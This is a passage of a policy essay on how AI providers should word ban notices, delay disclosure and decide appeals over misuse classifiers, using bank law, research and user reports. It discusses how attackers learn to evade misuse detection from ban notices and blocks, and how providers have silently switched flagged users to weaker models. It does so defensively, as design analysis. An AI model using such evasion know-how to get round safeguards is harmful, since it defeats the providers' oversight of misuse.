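After two searches, the guilty traveller is nearly certain that he has been flagged, while the innocent one still has good reason to blame chance after three. The innocent traveller therefore learns more from confirmation than the guilty one does, which strengthens the majority's argument.

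Williams's concern is stronger for people who aren't on the list. If officials confirmed every listing when asked, a terrorist who complained and received no confirmation would learn that the government hadn't noticed him, and his group could choose him for the next trip. An AI provider would create the same problem if it told anyone who asked whether their account had been flagged. It can avoid this by notifying users only when it restricts them, and declining to answer other questions about flags.

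The majority is clearly right about banned AI accounts. The user learns of the detection from the ban itself, without having to infer it from a pattern of searches, so keeping silent about it protects almost nothing.

A silent downgrade, in which the provider secretly gives a user poorer answers, is a harder case. Williams's argument has some merit here, because an attacker who doesn't notice may waste weeks on bad advice while the provider watches him. But an attacker usually tests his program and is likely to notice when it stops working, while a student who gets a worse explanation of a chemical reaction may believe it. At 8% precision, the provider would mislead about 11 innocent people for every misuser. Secrecy might be justified for a few days if the provider has strong evidence that an account is attacking someone, but it is hard to justify as a routine measure. Anthropic now shows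 a notice in the one area where it had planned to weaken Claude's answers secretly.

Williams's argument is strongest during a live investigation, when the provider has not yet restricted the account and the user may not know they are being watched. An innocent user loses little by not being told at this stage. But banning the account would alert a guilty user even if the provider gave no reasons, so the provider has to consider the risk of tipping off the user both when it decides whether to ban and when it writes the notice. If it needs to protect the investigation, it can leave the account open and block dangerous answers, as it already does for many users who are not under investigation. The secrecy should also expire unless someone actively extends it, because otherwise the provider could keep a case open just to avoid explaining itself.

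### How banks handle tipping off

Banks must report customers they suspect of money laundering, and the law restricts what they can tell those customers. In the UK, under the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, a bank employee who reveals such a report commits a crime if doing so is likely to harm an investigation, and can go to prison for up to two years. US law is stricter in one respect, since it forbids banks to tell anyone involved in a transaction that they have reported it, even if this would not harm an investigation.

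These laws protect the report and the investigation, and don't generally require a bank to hide unrelated reasons for closing an account. But if a bank explained every other closure, its silence would reveal that a closure was connected to a report. A cautious bank may therefore explain nothing, even to customers whose accounts it closes for ordinary commercial reasons.

The British government tightened the rules on closing bank accounts after several prominent disputes, including one over the politician Nigel Farage's account at Coutts, a private bank owned by NatWest. NatWest's chief executive left over that dispute, and Starling Trust, which covers banking supervision, reports that an independent review found the bank's communication about the closure inadequate. Under the new rules, banks must normally give 90 days' notice instead of two months. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) says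 they must also explain the closure in writing, in enough detail for the customer to understand it. They must tell customers how to complain, including any right to go to the Financial Ombudsman Service.

Banks can't use their contracts to escape these duties. The duties do have exceptions, including conflicts with other legislation (Linklaters, *UK unveils measures to curb de-banking*) and closures needed to prevent financial crime (Wellway, *New Rules Aim to Curb Sudden Bank Account Closures*). The rules also don't cover contracts made before April 28, 2026, although the law firm MFMac (2025) expects some banks to extend them to existing customers.

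The new rules may make a bank's silence more revealing. If banks explain most closures, a customer who receives no explanation has more reason to suspect that one of the exceptions applies to him. An AI provider would have the same problem if it gave reasons to everyone except people under investigation. It can avoid this, and still send notices that are true though incomplete, by telling every banned user which rule it applied and some of the conduct behind the ban, while withholding only the existence of any investigation.

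AI providers are freer than banks to explain a ban, because tipping-off laws for banks don't generally apply to them. A US court can order an online service not to tell a user about a warrant for her data, but the order doesn't necessarily stop the provider from explaining a ban.

### How people adapt to published and hidden rules

Strategic classification is the study of decisions about people who change their behaviour to get a better result. For example, someone might open a credit card hoping to improve his credit score. Most of this research concerns loans, jobs and university places, but it addresses the same question of whether the decision-maker does better by hiding the rule.

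Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, found that hiding a classifier can lead the decision-maker to make more mistakes. They compared people who see the current classifier with people who know only past ones and respond to a weighted average of them. When people have to guess the current classifier, the decision-maker can no longer predict how they will respond. In some worst cases, this multiplies the number of mistakes by 1 ÷ (1 − γ), where γ is the share of its weight that an old classifier keeps from one round to the next. If γ is 0.9, the decision-maker makes ten times as many mistakes.

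This is a mathematical result about worst cases, not a measurement of any real system, but something similar could easily happen with AI accounts. An engineer who reads on a forum that the word "exploit" gets people banned may start describing her work in vague terms. If the rumour is out of date, she has removed the context that would have shown a reviewer her work was legitimate.

In *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026) found advantages in revealing only part of the rule. They give the example of a firm that announces that its coding interview will test either problem-solving or algorithms, without saying which. A strong candidate is ready for both, while a weak one may not think it worth preparing for both. In a simulation with invented data, the classifier was 88.4% accurate when people knew the exact rule, 94.5% when they knew it was one of two, and 99.2%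 when they knew it was one of three.

They also ran simulations with US employment data. Accuracy rose as they allowed more ambiguity, then levelled off. But accuracy fell quickly towards 50% when they designed a rule for full disclosure and then made it vague. A provider therefore can't assume that describing an existing rule more vaguely will improve its decisions.

*Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025), a survey, describes work in which the decision-maker releases enough information for qualified people to pass, but not enough for unqualified people to imitate them. Similarly, the operator of a misuse classifier could disclose conditions that an honest user can easily meet and an attacker can't, such as having written authorisation from the program's owner.

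Hikri and Rosenfeld's results assume that people are cautious and make an effort only if it would succeed under every rule that might apply. An attacker who can open a new account for free has no reason to be so careful.

In *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, Geary and Gouk (2025) simulated decisions using datasets on house prices, credit defaults and card fraud. People in the simulations shared their results with one another, and 5% of the reports were wrong. At first, hiding a fixed rule worked at least as well as publishing a random mixture of two rules. On the card fraud data, hiding the rule had lost its advantage by the time people had pooled about 100 results. After that, the hidden rule was no more accurate than if everyone had known it from the start.

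Picking one of two rules at random kept its advantage even when both the rules and the method were published, because people still couldn't tell which rule they would face. At its best, this mixture was 8 to 15 percentage points more accurate than the best single rule, but it helped only when gaming was neither very easy nor very difficult. It would also be hard to use in a chatbot. Two people could send the same request and get different answers, which would be hard to justify on appeal. An attacker could also keep trying until he met the rule he could satisfy, unless the provider counted his failed attempts.

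The figure of 100 comes from small decision trees and wouldn't carry over to a misuse classifier, which is far more complex. But the mechanism matters, because attackers can pool the results of bans. They probably learn much more from visible blocks. A user sees a block within seconds and may see many in a day, but an account normally receives only one ban notice. A provider that shows every block gains little by refusing to confirm why it banned someone.

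### What explanations leak about a model

Explanations can also help someone copy a model or recover private data. In *SoK*, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) reviewed 25 studies of such attacks and concluded that no type of explanation is always unsafe and no defence always works. The danger depends on what the explanation contains, how the attacker gets it, and what the attacker wants and already knows.

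A counterfactual explanation, which the EU's Court of Justice suggested in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, describes how someone's case would have had to differ for the decision to change. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) reports that one counterfactual can be enough to reveal the entire rule of a linear classifier, which adds up weighted factors and compares the total with a threshold. The result holds only for certain ways of measuring how far the counterfactual is from the original case. It also requires an exact counterfactual, and a sentence about missing authorisation is far less precise.

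Withholding part of an explanation doesn't necessarily stop an attacker from copying a model. In *CUTPURSE*, Magara, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied services that classify rows of data and explain each result. They found that attackers could estimate one useful part of the explanation from their own data, so withholding it did not prevent copying, and that knowing which factors mattered most gave them no consistent advantage. The second finding is mildly encouraging for providers that want to give general reasons, though the models were much simpler than a misuse classifier. Oksuz and colleagues note that there is still little research of this kind on text and language models.

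Some attacks have reconstructed a person's private data from an explanation meant for that person. A detailed ban notice could similarly expose what someone discussed with a chatbot if a colleague or partner read it. The provider could email only a short notice and put the details behind a login that still works during the ban.

Oksuz and colleagues recommend comparing an attacker who has the explanation with the same attacker without it. Many studies change other things at the same time, so they can't show how much the explanation contributed. A provider could run this comparison on its own notices. It could hire two similar groups of testers to try to get past its safeguards, ban both, and give one group the full statement of reasons while telling the other only about the ban. If both groups need about as many attempts to succeed next time, withholding the reasons does little to protect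 the safeguards. The provider would need enough testers to detect a difference, and they would have to be about as skilled as real attackers.

### Delay, limits and more robust detection

Online game companies delay bans to protect their detection methods. Valve, which runs the Steam games store, may ban a cheater days or weeks after detecting the cheat, so that the cheat's makers can't easily tell what gave it away. Suppose an attacker sends an AI provider 50 requests a day. If the provider bans him at once, he will suspect the last few requests, but if it bans him at an unpredictable time within two weeks of the request that triggered the ban, he has up to 700 to consider.

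While a game delays a ban, honest players have to compete against the cheater. That is annoying in a game, but a similar delay is unacceptable if someone is using AI to write ransomware. An AI provider can block the dangerous requests immediately and delay only the ban, although the attacker will learn something from the blocks. It shouldn't ban the user first and explain later, because an innocent user would be locked out without knowing what to dispute. In the EU, hosting services also have to give reasons by the time a restriction starts.

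Game companies often ban cheaters in groups, which makes it harder for each cheater to tell what led to the ban. Grouping can also turn one fault into thousands of wrongful bans. In 2010, Valve wrongly banned about 12,000 players of *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2* over two weeks before reversing the bans. But when many people complain at once, a provider can more easily see that the complaints share a cause.

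A notice can describe detection in broad terms, since "An automated system flagged this conversation and an employee reviewed it" reveals no detection signal. It needs to describe the conduct more specifically, because "cyber abuse" gives the engineer nothing to answer and would not provide the gist of the allegations, which European courts require in serious cases.

Appeals also give attackers information. If a reviewer restores an account after hearing a particular story, others can tell the same one. A provider could allow one full appeal for each restriction, and another only if the user has new evidence. This limit would be hard on someone who misunderstood the accusation, so it is fair only if the original notice was clear. Oksuz and colleagues warn that although limits on use make attacks harder, an attacker can spread his attempts across several identities.

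Identity checks make repeated attempts more expensive. If getting each account past a check cost an attacker $50, 100 accounts would cost $5,000, which might deter a spammer but not a government. The provider could offer more detail, such as a list of every flagged conversation, to people who verify their identity. It should tell everyone else at least which rule was applied and give one example of the conduct. Otherwise, a researcher who works under a pseudonym would have to identify herself to find out what she had allegedly done.

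All these measures matter less if detection doesn't depend on one secret. Suppose a provider has a single signal that catches 94% of misusers. If attackers learn to avoid it, the provider catches none of them. Three independent signals that each catch 60% would together also catch about 94%, and if attackers learned to avoid one, the other two would still catch 84%. But each extra signal adds false positives, so the provider would have to raise the threshold for each one or check the flags more carefully before acting on them.

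## Writing the notice and the reasons

A penetration tester, who breaks into computer systems with their owners' permission, may send an AI model requests that look exactly like an attacker's. This makes it hard to write a notice for her.

Suppose a hotel chain hires her to test its booking website from November 3 to 5. Her contract lets her try to get past the login page, and she asks an AI model to write and adapt code for this. A misuse classifier flags the conversations. An employee of the AI provider reads them and finds no mention of permission, and on November 9 the provider permanently bans her for cyber misuse. She worked for two other clients that month.

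### What a notice should contain

| What the notice should state | What it lets the tester do |
|---|---|
| The restriction and how long it lasts | Decide whether to wait or move her work elsewhere |
| The rule | See that the dispute is about permission and not, say, payment |
| The kind of conduct | Recognise which job the provider means |
| The approximate dates | Find the right contract, or realise that someone else was using her account |
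| Whether software or a person made the decision | Ask for a human decision if she hasn't had one |
| What the provider withheld, and on what general ground | Know that the explanation is incomplete, and ask for an independent check of the rest |
| How to appeal, and by when | Gather documents in time |
| How to retrieve her data | Finish her report for the hotel chain |

Anthropic alone issued about 63,000 bans a day in the first half of 2026, too many for staff to write every notice by hand. Software can fill in most of the items from the account's records. Only the description of the conduct needs fresh writing, and a reviewer who has just read the conversation can add that in a sentence. For automatic bans, a language model could draft the sentence from the conversation and the rule alone, so that it can't reveal the classifier's score or signals.

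### Three notices for the same ban

The provider could send the tester this:

> We detected activity on your account that violates our Usage Policy (Cyber Abuse). We have revoked your access. To appeal, complete this form.

She can't tell which of her three jobs caused the ban. She could send all three contracts, but that would give the provider confidential papers about two clients who have nothing to do with the ban. She will more likely write that all her work is authorised, which an attacker would write too. She also doesn't know whether the ban is permanent or whether she can still get her notes.

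A provider that wanted to be more open might send this:

> Our classifier scored your November 4 conversation at 0.93, and we ban accounts above 0.90. Your score rose because you named the same live website in eleven requests within an hour and pasted in the output of a scanning tool. We have linked your account to two others that use the same payment card, and we are investigating all three.

An attacker who received this would spread his requests over a day, retype the tool's output, get a new card and warn whoever held the other two accounts. The tester gets plenty of detail but doesn't learn that the provider thinks she lacked permission. The one fact she might want to explain is the payment card, which belongs to her firm. A reviewer can get that explanation without revealing the link by asking everyone who appeals whether colleagues share their payment details.

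The third version gives her something to answer:

> On November 9, 2026 we closed your account. The closure is permanent unless you appeal successfully. Our Usage Policy forbids attempts to break into a computer system without its owner's permission. Between November 3 and 5, you asked our model for code to get past the login page of a live hotel booking website. We found no sign that the owner had agreed. You can log in to see an example of these conversations. Software flagged the conversations, and an employee then read them and decided to close your account. We do not explain how our software detects misuse, because that would help people avoid it. This notice may not cover everything we considered. You can appeal through this link until May 9, 2027. We ask that you send a contract or letter showing what the owner allowed you to test and when. You may black out prices and unrelated names.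 You can still log in to download your data, but we may hold back attack code until we decide your appeal.

The sentence about permission helps her most because it identifies the missing fact and the document that would supply it. It reveals no detection signal, since an attacker already knows he had no permission. An attacker might forge a contract, so whoever decides the appeal will have to check it.

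The notice gives days instead of exact times, which makes it harder for an attacker in her position to work out which request was flagged. If she sent 120 requests over the three days, he would have 120 to consider, but an exact time might leave only one. The example conversation also narrows the possibilities, so the provider should pick the most blatant one. The notice doesn't name the hotel chain, because someone else might read her email.

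Every notice should say that it may be incomplete, so that this statement doesn't reveal an investigation. The sentence about the employee should appear only when it is true.

Before adopting a template, a provider could give working penetration testers sample notices and an invented month of jobs, then count how many pick the right job and the right document.

### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google send

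OpenAI tells users to check their notice for the reason and next steps. It treats warnings, temporary suspensions and closures as separate decisions and asks users to appeal through the link for the decision they dispute. Anthropic doesn't promise users a reason on its help page about bans.

Users have published or described many of the notices they received. Someone who got a clear notice has less reason to post it, so these self-reports probably make companies' notices look vaguer than they are on the whole.

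OpenAI's notice may give only a category as the reason. In *Victim of the False-Positive Deactivation Wave, Without Even a Prior Notice*, an assistant professor of education reported that the notice cited "Cyber Abuse" without further explanation. The professor had already passed the identity check for OpenAI's trusted access scheme.

In *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, another user, sergeykomlev, described building a tool to export account records from their own software platform. About a day later, they received a cyber abuse warning. They appealed, but the reply did not identify which prompt triggered the warning, which section of the policy applied or what to avoid in future. An OpenAI employee called the request for this information useful feedback but had no timeline to offer.

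In *My Pro 5x Account Received a False “Cyber Abuse” Warning Email*, horiyuko157 asked which request had caused a warning and which policy that request broke. An OpenAI employee answered that "detailed detection information may not always be available". OpenAI could answer both questions without describing its detection methods, so its staff may be confusing the reasons for a warning with the methods used to detect misuse.

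A notice that names the rule is inadequate if the user can't work out what broke it. In *Banned for "Child Sexual Exploitation" (False Positive)*, jungwuk describes receiving an email that named the policy and mentioned an earlier warning, which jungwuk could not find. jungwuk first blamed instructions telling a chat moderation bot to delete sexual content involving children, then a few days later blamed a translation tool on a Minecraft server, which might have passed a stranger's message to the account. Either explanation could be right, but a user who has to guess may use their only appeal on the wrong one.

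Some of OpenAI's messages also misdescribe the restriction, according to users. One who lost access on July 9 wrote in *Account Deactivated* (2026) that OpenAI first promised to restore the account, then said it was upholding a "warning", though the account stayed closed. In *Help! Banned (API + everything)*, a doctoral student said that OpenAI withdrew a warning as a mistake but left the account locked. Perhaps the reviewers had reversed the warning but not a separate decision to lock the account. Software could prevent some of this confusion by using the account's current status to fill in the restriction named in each message.

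Anthropic's notices to banned users often describe the investigation instead of what the user allegedly did. Anthropic told Belo, a financial technology firm, that automated systems had found many signals of a violation and that staff had checked them, according to a screenshot reported by NDTV. No AI Lockout, a campaign site, published a notice that cites an "internal investigation of suspicious signals" but no specific policy or action. Being told that staff checked the signals doesn't help an innocent user explain them.

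The same phrase about signals is less of a problem when the rule makes clear what evidence to send. Amir6, in *None-US Claude users*, reported an Anthropic email in June 2026 that cited the policy on supported countries. Someone wrongly banned under that policy knows to send proof of location. By contrast, *Anthropic bans orgs without warning* could only guess whether conversations about fertilizer or GPS satellites had got a whole organisation banned. The organisation's administrators could no longer see their API usage or billing, although the API still worked and Anthropic sent a renewal bill.

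Some people seem to get no proper notice. In *I was banned from Claude for scaffolding a CLAUDE.md file*, a developer describes seeing an error message saying that the "organization has been disabled" and later receiving a credit note. He never got an explanation.

Google's published messages are shorter still. Users of Antigravity, its coding tool, have posted an error message saying that Google disabled the service "for violation of Terms of Service". The copy in *Antigravity / Gemini Code Assist Disabled (403 ToS Violation)*, from February 2026, adds an email address for reporting mistakes. The copy in *Appeal regarding account suspension for Antigravity IDE* tells the user to submit an appeal, while the copy in *False Positive ToS Restriction Appeal* gives no next step.

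That wording can cover very different conduct. In *Account Disabled (403 ToS) After Unknowingly Using OpenClaw*, Chiu admitted using a third-party tool that Google did not allow, and a reply apparently from Google's staff said the company was lifting bans of that kind. The user who posted *False Positive ToS Restriction Appeal* denied using any such tool. Google could have told both users whether it objected to their software or to what they asked the model to do.

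The companies also differ in how users can reach a notice after a ban. Banned Anthropic users can still log in to reach the appeal form and export their data. Members can also see which of their organisations are on hold and use a button to request a review. At OpenAI, a user who tries to log in may learn only that the account "has been deleted or deactivated", and OpenAI's *Oops! You do not have an account* advises checking for an email, including in the spam folder. The professor reported being unable to log in to export data, which included a parent's health records. OpenAI would need to offer a limited login before it could use the third notice above.

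### Restrictions that users can't see

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for its coding agent, in February 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex*, it had no definitive evidence that the model reached its "High" level of cybersecurity capability, but switched on the safeguards for that level as a precaution. If its classifiers detected possible cyber misuse, OpenAI could send the user's requests to GPT-5.2, a less capable model.

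OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* publicly warned developers that the company's safeguards might affect them while it adjusted its policies and classifiers. Programmers could not tell from this warning which model was answering them. On February 12, a subscriber noticed that Codex had become slower and "very different", turned on detailed logs, and found that GPT-5.2 was answering instead. The subscriber posted the log in *Ask HN* (2026).

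Some of these users had been flagged by mistake. In a discussion started by usefulposter, a commenter said that a bug had caused OpenAI to wrongly flag people for cyber abuse and that OpenAI appeared to have fixed it, but did not say how many people were affected. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026), an independent guide from April, refers to dozens of false positive complaints on Codex's public issue tracker, but nobody can tell from complaints how many users never noticed the switch.

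OpenAI responded to the secrecy. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user reposted what appears to be a company statement promising notices in every version of Codex, with a link to identity verification. By April, *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* reported that Codex displayed a notice when it switched models. Repeated flags could still move all of a user's requests to the weaker model.

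The secrecy had offered little protection anyway, because the log named the model and any attacker who checked it could see the switch.

In June 2026, OpenAI said that Codex would tell GPT-5.6 users when a request needed an extra check and let them choose a faster, less capable model. It also said this control would not switch models without telling users. The July version of OpenAI's page *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* leaves out both that promise and the earlier explanation of account-wide checks. Someone whose unrelated requests slow down can no longer learn the likely reason from that page, though the omissions don't show that OpenAI went back to silent switching.

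Anthropic dropped its plan to secretly weaken some of Fable 5's answers, but ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* reads the company's terms as still allowing it to block or alter outputs without telling the user. Even if that reading is correct, it doesn't show that Anthropic does this.

A misleading reason can also hide a restriction. A participant in *False Positive ToS Restriction Appeal* said that Google's Gemini API kept reporting an exhausted usage limit, which they believed was false. A billing or software fault could produce the same message, so this is weak evidence of a hidden restriction. If a provider did disguise a restriction this way, an innocent user would waste time on the wrong problem and might not think to appeal.

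People who use an AI model through another business's product may also miss the notice. When OpenAI restricts API access over suspected cyber activity, it returns the error code "cyber_policy" to the business's software. The business then decides what its customer sees. OpenAI could supply a plain-language notice with the code and require the business to pass it on to the customer.

A provider should give notice whenever a flag leads to a blocked, slower or weaker answer, or to a limit on the account.

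### When notice can wait

Delaying notice makes more sense for a restriction that a misuser might overlook than for a ban. Suppose an attacker has broken into a hospital's network, and the provider has started giving harmless but less useful answers to his most dangerous requests. The hospital needs two days to shut him out. If the provider tells him why his answers have changed, he might do his damage before then.

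The provider could delay notice if it has specific evidence that notice would endanger someone, if the police have asked in writing for time to protect an investigation, or if a law or court order forbids disclosure. A general fear that users will learn to avoid detection shouldn't count as a reason, because it would justify withholding every notice. In the EU, the Digital Services Act may give hosting services less freedom to delay.

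The investigator shouldn't approve a delay in sending the notice, because notice could spoil the investigation and the investigator loses nothing by staying silent. In an emergency, a manager outside the investigation could allow a 24-hour delay. For anything longer, a senior member of the appeals staff should decide, with legal advice, and record the harm expected from the notice, the evidence for it and why a less detailed notice wouldn't prevent it. OpenAI already puts human review and warnings before one comparable step, cutting off an individual user of a business's API product.

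Even if four out of five of these suspicions were correct, 100 approvals would leave 20 innocent people uninformed. Each approval could therefore last seven days, with at most two renewals. After 21 days, only a legal prohibition or a new police request with an end date should justify further delay. The provider should also end the delay early if the danger passes, for example once the hospital has secured its network.

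When an approval to delay notice lapses, the system should send the notice automatically. Otherwise an investigator could prolong the secrecy by forgetting the case. The late notice should give the date the restriction began and state that the provider delayed telling the user. The time limit for an appeal should start when the user receives the notice.

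## Deciding the appeal

The penetration tester banned on November 9 knows from her notice what the provider thinks she did and which document to send. She still has to get that document to someone who can restore her account.

### Reaching a reviewer

An appeal route has to work for people who have lost access to their account and sometimes their email. OpenAI asks banned users to appeal through the link in their notification email. Anyone who can't open the email can use a web form, and anyone who never received one can contact support by chat. Anthropic's form requires users to log in, which they can still do after a ban. This ties each appeal to the right account, but it may shut out someone whose login an intruder has taken over. According to Google's *Your account is disabled*, people who lose a whole Google Account also sign in to appeal. Developers who lose access to Gemini through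 Google Cloud appeal in its online console.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route | Emailed link, web form or support chat | Form behind a login | Form behind a login, or the cloud console |
| Time for an answer | Aims for 10 business days in the UK | No target on its help page, which warns of delays | Two business days for a cloud appeal, according to one user |
| Reviewer | "Our team" | Its Safeguards team | A Google reviewer for some second appeals |
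| Second appeal | Not promised, and some users report being refused one | Not promised | Up to two appeals for some violations |

Google sometimes takes much longer to answer appeals than users expect. In *Gemini Access Blocked for “Policy Violation”*, a developer said that Google had promised an answer in two business days but had not replied after 14 days, and that he couldn't buy a support plan to follow up. Another developer, in *Google Cloud account restricted for Gemini API project*, had three cases marked "In Progress", the latest for over a month.

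An automatic acknowledgement costs the provider almost nothing and should give the tester a case number, a copy of what she sent, and the date by which the provider will decide. OpenAI asks for user and organisation IDs, which a locked-out user may not have written down, so the deactivation notice should include them. At least one OpenAI email, quoted in *Account Deactivated*, gave the organisation ID.

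If the provider misses its own deadline, it could reopen the account and block only the risky requests, unless a manager records a reason not to. Without this rule, the delay would harm only the user. Attackers might try to flood the queue to trigger the rule, so the manager should be able to suspend it during a surge.

### Sorting by urgency

An appeal should be decided out of turn if delay would do harm that the provider can't undo later, for example if a whole organisation has lost access or a user needs health records stored in the account. Deadlines can also make an appeal urgent. Helton (2026), in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, wrote that AI agents greatly speed up red-team work (simulated attacks on a client). A tester who loses her agent in the middle of a three-day job may not finish it.

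Everyone who appeals has a reason to claim urgency, including attackers, so the provider can ask for one fact it can check, such as the date in a contract or the number of staff locked out. The provider should review urgent appeals sooner but hold them to the same standard as other appeals.

The provider should also look for appeals that share a cause. In a July 2026 discussion, *Account Deactivated*, a user asked about claims that OpenAI was refusing appeals after a bug had closed accounts. OpenAI's staff confirmed that "a known issue" had wrongly deactivated some accounts, and told people still locked out to open a support ticket. When appeals over one rule suddenly increase, the provider should stop refusing them until it has ruled out a fault. If it finds one, it should reopen the appeals it has already refused.

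### What the reviewer needs

The reviewer should be someone who didn't make the first decision and doesn't work for the person who did. The reviewer needs to see the flagged conversation, the conversations around it and the user's answer, because the classifier's score alone shows only that something triggered it.

The person reviewing an appeal needs the power to reverse the decision. OpenAI withdrew its warning to one doctoral student, but the student's account stayed locked. The student wrote in *Help! Banned (API + everything)* that the specialist who had cleared the warning didn't answer further replies. A reviewer should be able to lift every restriction based on the same flag in one step.

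Even a reviewer with that power may defer to the classifier. The tester's conversations contain code for getting past a login page, and the classifier probably scored them highly because of that code, so a reviewer who counts both the code and the score against her is counting the same fact twice. The reviewer should read the conversation and her answer, write down a provisional view, and only then look at the score and the first reviewer's reasons. If he then changes his mind, he should record why.

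If the provider kept no copy of the conversation, the reviewer can ask the user for one. An attacker could edit their copy, but the provider could detect this if it had stored a digital fingerprint of each flagged conversation, a short code computed from the text, which won't match an altered copy. A provider that can't examine the conduct at all shouldn't uphold a permanent ban based only on a detection score.

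### How sure the reviewer should be

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't say on their appeal pages how sure a reviewer must be to uphold a ban. Suppose the reviewer thinks there is a 40% chance that the tester was attacking the hotel chain. Under reasonable suspicion, the standard for the US watchlist, she stays banned even though he thinks she is probably innocent. She gets her account back if the provider has to show that misuse is more likely than not.

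The provider should have to show that misuse was at least more likely than not before it upholds a permanent ban. The burden should fall on the provider because the tester can't prove that she never intended harm. This standard matches the 50% threshold calculated earlier for a ban that stops only 90% of a misuser's harm. If someone's living depends on the account, the provider should need clearer evidence.

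Under that standard, the reviewer can give a biologist her account back and still block dangerous requests on much weaker evidence. This matters for biological weapons, where the standard alone seems too generous because even a 10% chance of misuse is alarming.

### The penetration tester's appeal

The tester could send several kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | What it shows | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
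| Contract or authorisation letter | The owner agreed to this test on these dates | Call the hotel chain on a number from its public website |
| Letter from her employer | Testing is her job | Contact the firm independently |
| Security qualification | She has the skills, but not necessarily permission | Ask the body that issued it |
| Draft report written before the ban | She was treating the work as a job for the hotel chain | Look up the date in the provider's records |
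| Code placed on the hotel's website | Someone controls the site | An intruder could also place it there |

Website owners often prove control by publishing a code on their site, but that is poor evidence here because the provider suspects her of breaking into the site, and an intruder could publish the code too. A contract is better, but an attacker could forge one to match his requests. The draft report is harder to fake for the appeal, since the provider's records show that she wrote it before she knew about the ban.

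The reviewer should contact the hotel chain using details he found himself, because a forged letter may include an accomplice's phone number. With the tester's permission, he asks only whether the chain authorised her to test the booking site from November 3 to 5. He doesn't describe her conversations. Companies often keep security tests secret from most of their staff, so he should ask for the manager named in the contract rather than rely on a receptionist's "no".

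How much this helps depends on how often attackers could produce the same evidence. Suppose the chance of misuse before she replies is 81%, which was the precision after the second check in the earlier example. The other figures below are also assumptions.

| What she provides | Honest users who could | Misusers who could | Chance of misuse afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | – | 81% |
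| A contract nobody has checked | 70% | 20% | 55% |
| The unchecked contract and an earlier draft report | 21% | 2% | 29% |
| A contract that the hotel chain confirms | 60% | 0.1% | 0.7% |

An unchecked contract therefore isn't quite enough. If the hotel chain doesn't reply but she has the draft report, the reviewer should restore her account and keep blocking attack code until someone confirms the contract. If the chain confirms the contract, he should restore everything, since 0.7% is below the 1.4% needed to justify even a temporary block.

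If the hotel chain denies arranging any test, the reviewer should ask her to explain the denial before deciding, in case he reached the wrong department or a contractor had hired her. If she can't explain it, he should uphold the ban and consider warning the hotel chain.

Not everyone can get a client to vouch for them. The recruiter tanwe, who blamed pasted résumés for a ban, offered OpenAI other evidence: job postings, records from recruitment software, proof of who owned the company's domain, and the prompts. The prompts were the most useful, because a reviewer could have seen in minutes whether tanwe had asked for summaries of candidates or for working attack code. OpenAI may already have had the prompts.

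### The decision and a second review

The reviewer should answer the point that the user made. A refusal could read:

> You told us the hotel chain had authorised the test. We contacted its head office, which said it had not. We have therefore upheld the closure. If you have other evidence of permission, you can ask by June 30 for a second review.

This lets the tester see what she still has to disprove without revealing anything about the classifier to an attacker. By contrast, tanwe received a template saying only that OpenAI was upholding its decision and would consider no further requests.

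A different reviewer should handle the second review, and the user should have to present new evidence or identify a specific mistake. Google tells users before they submit their first appeal that they get only two, so they know to include everything. OpenAI's refusals are not always as final as they sound. In *Codex "Cyber Abuse" False Positive*, a developer asked for a "reappeal" with new context after a final rejection. Staff also took up tanwe's case after the refusal, but that route helps only people who know to post on OpenAI's public forum and are willing to describe an accusation of cyber abuse there.

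A second review must also be able to change the result. The last stage of review for the US No Fly List had not removed or downgraded anyone by April 2024, though very few people had reached it. A provider should count how often its second reviewers disagree with the first. If they almost never do, it should test them with some refusals it knows are wrong.

### What human review would cost

Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026. Reviewing each one for 15 minutes would take 99,500 hours, enough work for about 110 full-time reviewers who each spend 900 hours on appeals in six months. If an hour cost $60 including overheads, the reviews would cost about $6 million, or $15 per appeal.

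Sorting can reduce this. Anthropic doesn't publish how its appeals divide between misuse and other grounds, so the split below is invented:

| Kind of appeal | Appeals | Minutes each | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location, payment or shared login | 238,800 | 3 | 11,940 |
| Straightforward misuse | 119,400 | 15 | 29,850 |
| Difficult misuse | 39,800 | 45 | 29,850 |
| Total | 398,000 | 10.8 on average | 71,640 |

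The provider would need about 80 reviewers instead of 110, and difficult cases would get three times as much review time. But if the sorting put 5% of the difficult cases in the three-minute pile, about 2,000 people would get a hurried answer. They might include users whose stolen accounts look like a login problem, and people who write short appeals because English isn't their first language. Any reviewer should be able to move a case to a slower pile, and the user should be able to see and dispute its category.

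If one in five of the 356,000 people whose appeals failed asked for a second review, and each review took half an hour, the provider would need 40 more reviewers. Asking them for new evidence should reduce that number.

### When an AI reviewer is acceptable

AI could do much of this work, but most of the time saved would come from letting it refuse appeals. Anthropic reversed about 42,000 bans on appeal in that half-year. If AI could safely approve half of those without human review, the company would save 5,250 hours, or the work of about six reviewers. If AI refused 70% of all appeals, the company would save nearly 70,000 hours, or the work of about 77 reviewers. But if those refusals included 5% of the 42,000 successful appeals, 2,100 people would wrongly stay banned.

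An AI can reasonably approve an appeal when the restriction is minor or a document, such as proof of location, settles the question. It can also refuse appeals against short, narrow blocks if the user can then ask for a person to review the decision. Only a person should refuse an appeal against a permanent ban, though the AI could still gather the relevant conversations and check dates. If that cut the average review from 15 minutes to 8, about 59 people could decide all 398,000 appeals. The AI shouldn't recommend a result, because the reviewer may simply agree with it.

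In March 2026 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, said it would give AI more power to judge accounts and handle appeals, according to *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026). Meta later laid off thousands of staff, including people who did this work. A Meta spokesman said the company's new moderation tools made 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and caught 10% more violations.

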